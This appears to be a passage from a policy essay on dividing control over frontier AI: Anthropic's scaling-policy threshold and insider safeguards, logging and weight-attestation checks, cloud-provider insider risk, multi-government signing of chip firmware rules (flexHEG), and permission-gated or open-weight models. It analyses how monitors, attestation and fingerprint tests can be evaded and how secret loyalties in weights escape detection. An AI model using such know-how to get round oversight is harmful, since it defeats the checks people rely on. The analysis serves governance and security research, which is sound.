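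On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had reached this stage. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company disclosed this in an amendment to the filing for its stock market listing. Under the policy, the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects a doubling of the pace of AI progress, probably because of automated research. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on observations of current ones. It said it was still "evaluating the implications".

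Anthropic's own reasoning implies that a developer in its position should now have controls that its chief executive can't bypass. Anthropic hasn't said publicly whether it has such controls.

The threshold may affect Anthropic's formal obligations less than one would expect. Under the policy, the company must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold. It has also promised to delay its work if its protections aren't good enough and either of two conditions holds. The first is that it has, or will soon have, such a model and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. The second is that it has strong evidence that every rival that has such a model, or will soon have one, has strong protections. But the day before the filing, Anthropic published a document saying, with some uncertainty, that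 its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that this statement and the filing can both be true, since the statement is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is going. Anthropic could therefore be past the threshold as a company and still have no model that triggers these obligations.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final judgment on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other companies' models already pose. Changes to the policy need the board's approval, and the board must consult the trust.

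Employees provide another check. At least 200 must receive each risk report without redactions, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Until July 2026, all staff with ordinary clearance were supposed to receive the unredacted reports, but Anthropic reduced the number because some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely. Restricting access to prevent theft can also keep information from potential whistleblowers.

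### Watching everything

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as updated on 19 October 2026, sets a target of 1 January 2027 for reaching an "eyes on everything" state. By then, Anthropic wants to have comprehensive, central records of all its critical development work and to use AI to check them for security threats and worrying behaviour.

This would mainly make it harder to act unseen. An executive could still act alone by ordering an engineer to change a training run, and the logs would show it only after it began. If the warnings go only to people who answer to the chief executive, the system will be a better check on junior staff than on him. It would help to send some warnings directly to a board member or an outside evaluator, and to run the search with a second AI model that the same people can't alter.

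Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. It runs on the systems that answer real requests. This addresses a gap left by hashes, which can confirm that the weights in storage are unchanged but not that the company's servers are running them. Attestation could help close the same gap on hardware that supports it.

One way to do such a check is to rerun a random sample of requests with approved weights and compare the results. Suppose somebody secretly swapped the model for one customer who sends 1,000 requests a day, and a perfectly accurate checker reran 1% of them. The checker would almost certainly catch the swap on the first day. If the swap affected only one request, the chance of catching it would be 1%.

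While building the prototype, the company began signing all the text that its models send between internal systems, so that any alteration would show. The signatures have helped it find one extremely rare and harmless fault, which is a good sign that they work, though nobody has yet had to use them against deliberate tampering. Like a hash, the check can't reveal a secret loyalty already in the approved weights.

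Anthropic no longer routinely runs one check that was closer to that problem. It used to examine a representative sample of the data and rewards it uses in the later stages of training, to see whether they matched Claude's constitution, the public document on how Claude should behave. Anthropic says it stopped because the check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching. A later repeat also found nothing.

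A check against insiders can also deter people from trying anything, and a count of problems found doesn't measure that benefit. Stopping the check may still be reasonable if it is expensive and duplicates others, but repeating it occasionally at unpredictable times would preserve some of the deterrent at a much lower cost.

### Are a cloud provider's staff insiders?

Even if everyone at Anthropic behaves perfectly, people at other companies might be able to steal Claude's weights, because Anthropic runs Claude on those companies' computers. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, argued that this probably put Anthropic in breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host Claude in their data centres.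 Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of them ordered a team to steal the weights, the team could get physical access to the machines, and with enough access a competent team could probably extract the weights.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies the same protections in every cloud and had made no exceptions. Anthropic says its partners must have controls equivalent to its own, including protection against insiders. Clinton also told Habryka that the May 2025 revision dealt with his concern.

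Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, argued that "insider" includes people at partner companies who have authorised access, so the exclusion covers the most dangerous of them. He cited the definition used by the US government's cybersecurity agency, which he thought supported this. He also doubted that cloud companies have teams whose job is to steal from their partners.

Habryka answered that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic read the word that way. He estimated the broad definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky didn't think thousands of people at the partners had authorised access. That doesn't settle what to call a data centre manager who has no permission to handle the weights but could still reach the machines.

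Habryka's reading of the 2025 policy seems more natural, because Anthropic attached its definition to the words "internal employees". But Anthropic's position is stronger as an estimate of the danger. A cloud provider caught stealing from a customer would risk prosecution and the trust of its other customers, and Amazon and Google also own large stakes in Anthropic. Habryka himself estimated only about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worthwhile in the following year.

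Technical protections such as those in AWS's Nitro servers also make theft harder, though they may not stop people who can tamper with the hardware. The smallest controlling group is the same whether or not these people count as insiders under the policy. If one provider's executives could have the weights copied, that provider belongs on the list as a single party.

Anthropic has since removed the detailed lists of attackers from its main policy. In its industry-wide recommendations, it now says that the leading companies wouldn't need to treat one another as threats to their model weights if a credible safety regime covered them all. That would make things easier for companies that rent computers from their rivals, but it relies on the regime to catch the sort of executive Habryka had in mind.

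### What other developers have published

In *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI described a rule similar to Anthropic's. Staff need approval from more than one person to reach storage that contains model weights, and permission to use sensitive resources expires after a set time.

Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) included a security level at which people outside the core research team could no longer access model weights on their own, with exceptions for business needs. Later versions refer instead to the security levels in a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, the third of which is partly meant to reduce the risk from employees. Google's engineers have published much more about two-person controls on ordinary services than the other developers have, but these publications don't show how Google protects its most advanced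 models.

In its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), Meta planned to restrict a high-risk model to a core research team and a critical-risk model to a small number of experts. This limits how many people have access but doesn't prevent one of them from acting alone. Limits on access also stop mattering once a company publishes a model's weights, as Meta did with its Llama models.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) aims for security good enough to stop a motivated thief who doesn't work for a state. The company's most specific promise about its own employees is the one it made after the Grok incident, to have someone review changes to the instructions.

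None of these four companies appears to have published a rule that explicitly binds its chief executive. They may have stronger controls than they describe, since security teams have good reasons not to publish details. But they could say that such a control exists, and let an outside evaluator confirm it, without explaining how it works.

### The cost to research

The main objection to dividing control is that it slows down research. Forethought accepts that many of its proposals would take time to set up and reduce productivity afterwards. It adds that detailed logs can create legal risks, because a court might order the company to hand them over. A company that adopts these measures alone may also fall behind a less careful rival, and Anthropic gives this reason for not committing to its own recommendations.

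The staff time needed for approvals depends heavily on which actions require them. Suppose a company has 500 researchers who each start four fine-tuning runs a day, and a second person needs five minutes to check each run. The checks would take about 167 hours a day, the full working time of 21 people, and most of these reviewers would soon be approving runs without reading them. If software approved the routine runs and referred 2% to a person, these checks would take a little over three hours a day. The company would then have to protect the software from the people whose runs it approves.

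Anthropic built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security and ran real workloads on it to measure how much productivity it would lose. It plans to start running some models in isolated environments soon. In May 2026, however, after early discussions, it was sceptical that moving to fully isolated networks was feasible within a year or two, when it thought very powerful AI might arrive.

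The objection has two good replies. First, developers need many of these controls anyway. A second approver, a log and a limit on outgoing data also help against foreign spies, criminals and misbehaving AI systems, so it's unfair to weigh their whole cost against only the small chance that an executive plans a coup. Second, the cost isn't fixed. Google's engineers expected their rules on live systems to prevent enough accidents to save more than the rules cost. Forethought wants researchers to start developing cheaper controls now, so that companies will adopt them and keep using them when under pressure.

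AI can also reduce the work of review, but it may undermine the controls. Anthropic has used Claude since 2025 to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. If reviewers come to rely on Claude for important changes too, an insider who could alter it could weaken the check on her own work. At least one reviewer should therefore work without Claude, or use another company's model, when reviewing changes to training code or the approval system.

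## Sharing control of AI chips and models

A developer that divides control among its own staff can still decide, as a company, to stop doing so, and its rivals may never divide control at all. Some researchers therefore want to build limits into the specialised chips that every leading developer needs, and have several governments share control of those limits. Others want models that run only with permission, or want developers to give up control by publishing the weights.

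### A chip that enforces rules

The most detailed proposal for chips is a three-part report written for ARIA, a British government research agency. In the first part, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe a security system called flexHEG, based on an idea of their co-author David Dalrymple. It has two physical parts and an optional set of rules:

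- A sealed **enclosure** surrounds the AI chip and its memory. If sensors detect tampering, the device wipes its secret keys, and it can also blow tiny fuses that disable the chip for good.
- A small **guarantee processor** sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read everything that goes in or out. Its design is public, so that rival governments can check it for back doors.
- A **ruleset** tells the guarantee processor what to refuse, such as training a very large model that hasn't passed certain safety tests.

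Without a ruleset, the guarantee processor only signs statements about what the chip has done. This resembles attestation but can cover a whole training run. For example, a developer could prove that it trained a model with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations without revealing the exact number or how the model works.

Counting operations across many chips can count the same work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip added the incoming total to its own, A would record 5,000 operations instead of 3,000. The second part of the report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), proposes avoiding this by keeping a separate count for every chip that contributed.

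A developer might also split a large training run into several smaller ones and disguise the results of each as ordinary data for the next. Petrie and Aarne suggest holding back outside data for about three months unless an auditor has checked it. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, they estimate that a run ten times as large would take at least 30 months.

### One rule change, from proposal to enforcement

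Suppose five approvers control the ruleset: the United States, China, the European Union, India, and a group of smaller states that acts as one. They want to lower the limit on training runs from 10²⁷ operations to 10²⁶.

1. Engineers write new firmware, the built-in software of the guarantee processor, with the lower limit and a higher version number.
2. Each approver's experts examine the code. An approver that agrees signs the firmware's hash with its private key.
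3. The operator of a data centre receives the firmware and the signatures. The chips don't need an internet connection, since someone can carry the files in on a disk.
4. The guarantee processor recomputes the hash and checks the signatures against a list of the approvers' public keys. It ignores strangers and duplicates. If enough valid signatures remain, it installs the firmware and will not go back to an older version.
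5. An operator who prefers the old limit can keep it only until the old firmware expires, perhaps after three months. A clock inside the device enforces this. The chip then stops working until the operator installs the new version.

Petrie and Aarne describe another way to force updates, in which chips need a regularly renewed licence that names the oldest version they may run. Shorter licence periods bring new rules into force sooner but make more work for operators.

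The approvers can use the same procedure to change the list of approvers or the number of signatures, so the regress that applies to every rule applies here too. Dalrymple originally planned to limit what future rulesets could contain, so that no later version could, for example, make chips report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this probably wasn't feasible in early versions. Somebody would have to define terms such as "back door" precisely enough for a chip to recognise one, and put the definition in a layer of firmware that nobody could ever correct.

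### Who can block a change

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) starts from a rule that every approver must sign. The main alternative is to require signatures from only a large majority of approvers.

| Signatures needed | Who can block a change | Who can be outvoted | Approvers an attacker must capture to impose a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
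| 5 of 5 | Any one approver | Nobody | Five |
| 4 of 5 | Any two | Any one | Four |
| 3 of 5 | Any three | Any two | Three |

Requiring unanimous approval protects each approver from the others, but it also lets the approver least worried about AI limit how strict the rules can be. Adding approvers slows agreement and probably loosens the rules.

If a change needs four of five signatures, four approvers could pass a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly by the fifth, perhaps to make it share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto, which extra votes can provide. If the United States and China have two votes each, the other three approvers have one each, and a change needs six of the seven votes, then either of the two can block a change alone, but any of the other three would need an ally to do so.

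### When an approver refuses to renew

Every version expires, so if renewing the current rules also took all five signatures, any one approver could shut down every chip in the system by refusing to sign for three months. A state that had secretly found a way round the controls on its own chips would be especially tempted to do this.

Aarne and Petrie address this by letting fewer approvers extend the current version. But after all five have agreed to stricter rules, one could quietly sign an extension of the old version for its own data centres, where the chips cannot detect that a newer version exists.

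| Signatures needed to extend | Who could shut down the chips by refusing | Who could secretly keep the old rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five together | Any one |
| 3 | Any three | Any three |
| 5 | Any one | All five together |

The sizes of the two groups always add up to six, so making one kind of abuse harder makes the other easier. A better solution may be to keep each approver's key in a device that numbers its signatures and refuses to sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. Chips could also attest which version they are running, but a state could claim that any missing chips had been lost in transit.

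A captured approver is a bigger problem under unanimity than the first table suggests, because it can block repairs even though it can't impose a rule alone. If its new rulers know of a flaw that frees their own chips from the rules, they can refuse to sign the fix, and an extension only keeps the flawed version running. The other four can't expel the captured approver either, because changing the list needs its signature. Aarne and Petrie think key states could reject the arrangement just because they might end up as the only ones still bound by the rules.

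With a four-of-five rule, the other four could repair the flaw and replace the approver. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different changes, so one compromise would be to require four signatures for a repair and five for a new restriction. Someone would then have to check that changes labeled as repairs didn't add restrictions.

### What engineers still have to solve

The enclosure has to keep attackers out while letting heat escape. A single Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to pass through the wall. Chips also break down, and technicians have to break the seal to replace one. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably break into today's best enclosures, though nobody outside those governments knows what this would cost per device. The enclosure would still make the cheap attacks on server memory harder, because the memory would be inside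 it.

The guarantee processor is also what *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls "a single point of failure", since an attacker who defeats it defeats the whole device. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks throughout the AI chip, and suggests the blocks could require permission from several independent parties. This approach would need a great deal of help from the chips' designers.

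Writing the rules may be harder than protecting them. A chip that searches a program for security holes does the same calculations whether its user wants to repair or exploit them. Even recording what the chips do is difficult at scale. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a full log for 100,000 chips would grow by a gigabyte every second, so the processors would have to summarise it as they went along.

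Petrie and Aarne estimated that building the system into the leading chips would take one to four years, and that it would take roughly another three to four for those chips to displace older ones at the frontier.

### Ways out of the agreement

A state with its own chip factories could go back to making chips without the feature. Aarne and Petrie reply that this would be slow enough for others to react, and that no state can currently make the most advanced chips by itself. States could also stockpile older chips, so the approvers would need inspectors in the factories and a register of chips.

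A factory could also sabotage some of the devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of one in a thousand in detail. If an attacker slipped in 1,000 sabotaged devices, the chance of catching at least one this way would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker would need a great many sabotaged devices to break the limit on training, but might need only one to steal a finished model.

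Whether states would stay in the agreement depends on what they expect from leaving. Suppose the agreement is worth 1 to a state, winning a race to build powerful AI is worth 1.5, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If the first state to leave has a 75% chance of winning, leaving is worth 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.125, ignoring the risk of catastrophe. Staying becomes the better choice if the race has more than about an 11% chance of ending in catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie's own model gives a similar threshold of about 10%. But a government that thinks the danger is much smaller, or values winning much more, would leave.

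### A switch worth capturing

The same signatures that could stop a dangerous training run could also stop a political opponent from using AI. Whoever controlled enough approvers could slow or switch off AI chips around the world, a power nobody has today. Aarne and Petrie accept that the system would have "significant potential for abuse".

They would put the controls only on specialised AI chips, not personal devices, and have states commit in law to using them only against threats to international security. Their main safeguard is that several states must agree. The signing rule can also be set to make chips harder to switch off. If a chip needs a licence to run and any one of the five approvers can issue it, the chip switches off only when all five refuse. But one reckless approver can then keep anybody's chips running.

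As a last protection, the chips could have a permanent *baseline* that would allow any computation on a small enough group of chips and any program that the approvers had once declared safe. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights, but say it would be very hard to build into early versions. A flaw in the baseline might also be permanent.

These protections work best when the approvers distrust one another. They protect citizens much less if all five governments want the same thing, such as silencing critics. Aarne and Petrie answer that governments will build such a system only if they come to see AI as no less dangerous than nuclear technology, and that they would then impose some kind of control even without it, probably with less privacy and fewer countries involved. That prediction is reasonable, but anyone who captured the ruleset could stop every chip at once, which inspectors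 can't do.

The safer choice is to leave out the ruleset and use the chips only to prove what they have done. Aarne and Petrie think this might also make an agreement more stable. If one side cheats, the other can respond immediately because it can still use its own chips however it wants. The drawback is that nothing physically prevents the first violation.

### What exists in late 2026

No chipmaker appears to have announced an AI chip whose rules can change only when several governments sign the change. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne cited a prototype that measured a chip's power use and estimated that an outside team would need $10 million to $100 million to develop a working system.

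US lawmakers have focused on the narrower question of where chips are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop chip smuggling to China. As Rehman (2026) explains in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the government up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. The government can choose among several kinds, including periodic inspections and "ping" checks, in which a chip exchanges signals with a server at a known location. Signals can't travel faster than light, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Rehman's main complaint is that inspections should be random, because a smuggler who knows the date can move chips before the inspectors arrive.

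The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could track the chips.

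The bill doesn't create a shared switch. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by CAIS Action Fund, quotes a clause that rules out reading the bill as requiring a kill switch. One government would also run the whole scheme. The bill could still help produce the parts that flexHEG needs. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* summarises a Senate version that orders a study of tamper prevention and of ways to verify what chips are computing. The government could later make such measures compulsory.

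The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), relaying a Bloomberg story, reports that the House's defence bill includes the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on track to pass the new export controls within days.

### Models that need permission to run

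An owner might also control a model running on chips without such controls. In *OML*, Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) set out to design a model that anyone can download but that works properly only with the owner's permission. A user sends the owner a hash of her question, and the owner returns a signed token for it. The model's answer is useless unless she supplies that token.

If the check is a separate step in the program, the user can delete it, because she has the whole program on her computer. The check therefore has to be built into the model's calculations in a way that makes removing it about as hard as training a new model. Even then, she could train a copy on the answers she is allowed to get. In Cheng and colleagues' formula, the number of answers that is enough for a good copy grows with the model's complexity and quadruples each time she halves the error she will accept.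 An owner who wants to prevent copying has to limit how many answers she gets.

| Method | Effect on speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scramble the program to hide the check | Almost none | A determined attacker may unscramble it |
| Run the check and the model inside a protected area of a chip | Moderate | Users must trust the hardware, which attackers have broken |
| Keep the model and the question encrypted during the calculation | 1,000 to 100,000 times slower | A one-second answer would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours |
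| Hide "fingerprints" in the model | Almost none | The owner finds out only after somebody has misused the model |

Cheng and colleagues have built the last of these. They train the model to give particular answers to secret questions. A company that hosts the model puts down a deposit and promises to get permission for every query. Testers posing as customers then ask some of the secret questions. If the model gives the secret answer and there is no record of permission, the company loses money. A host that skipped permission for 10% of its queries would have about a 0.5% chance of getting past 50 such tests.

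In experiments, a fairly small model could hold about 1,000 fingerprints with almost no loss of quality, and at least half usually survived further training. The method can catch a business that sells access to the public, but not someone who runs the model in private. The threat of losing a deposit also doesn't deter a thief, who never paid one.

Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath (2025), in *Training AI to be Loyal*, propose the same system for community-owned models. Their first, Dobby, is a version of Meta's Llama that they trained to favour personal freedom and cryptocurrency. Under their scheme, hosts may use a model only with the community's approval. In practice, their organisation, Sentient, runs the platform that signs each permission and judges violations. Unless several independent parties share the platform's key, the smallest controlling group is Sentient alone.

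### Publishing the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up control of that version. Anyone who has a copy can run it, study it, change it and pass it on, and neither the developer nor a court can recall every copy. For users, this is the strongest protection against a controller. A hospital, for example, can run the model on its own machines without sending patients' data to anyone, and keep the same version for ten years. Cheng and colleagues point out that the owner of a closed service can filter questions, alter answers or replace the model without asking users.

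The developer also loses the power to correct mistakes. It can publish a safer version, but it can't make anyone switch, and users can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. If the model turns out to be good at helping people build weapons, they will still be able to use it for that. The developer may also earn less, which Cheng and colleagues believe leaves too little money for new open models.

Some control over a model remains after publication. The people who trained it decided what it learned, so if they gave it a secret loyalty, every copy has it. Users also depend on the developer for the next version and on whoever owns enough chips to run a large model.

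Rules built into chips could let someone control open models again, since a chip could block a model that anyone is free to download. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may make AI less safe, and recommends controls on hardware instead. It concedes that older chips would run for years with few or no such controls. People who value open models therefore have particular reason to care who signs the chips' rules and whether the baseline is permanent.

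If a model could do little harm, the protection that publishing it gives users is probably worth the loss of control. A developer could first run a more dangerous model as a closed service for several months. Like a delay on a software upgrade, this leaves time to find mistakes while somebody can still fix them.
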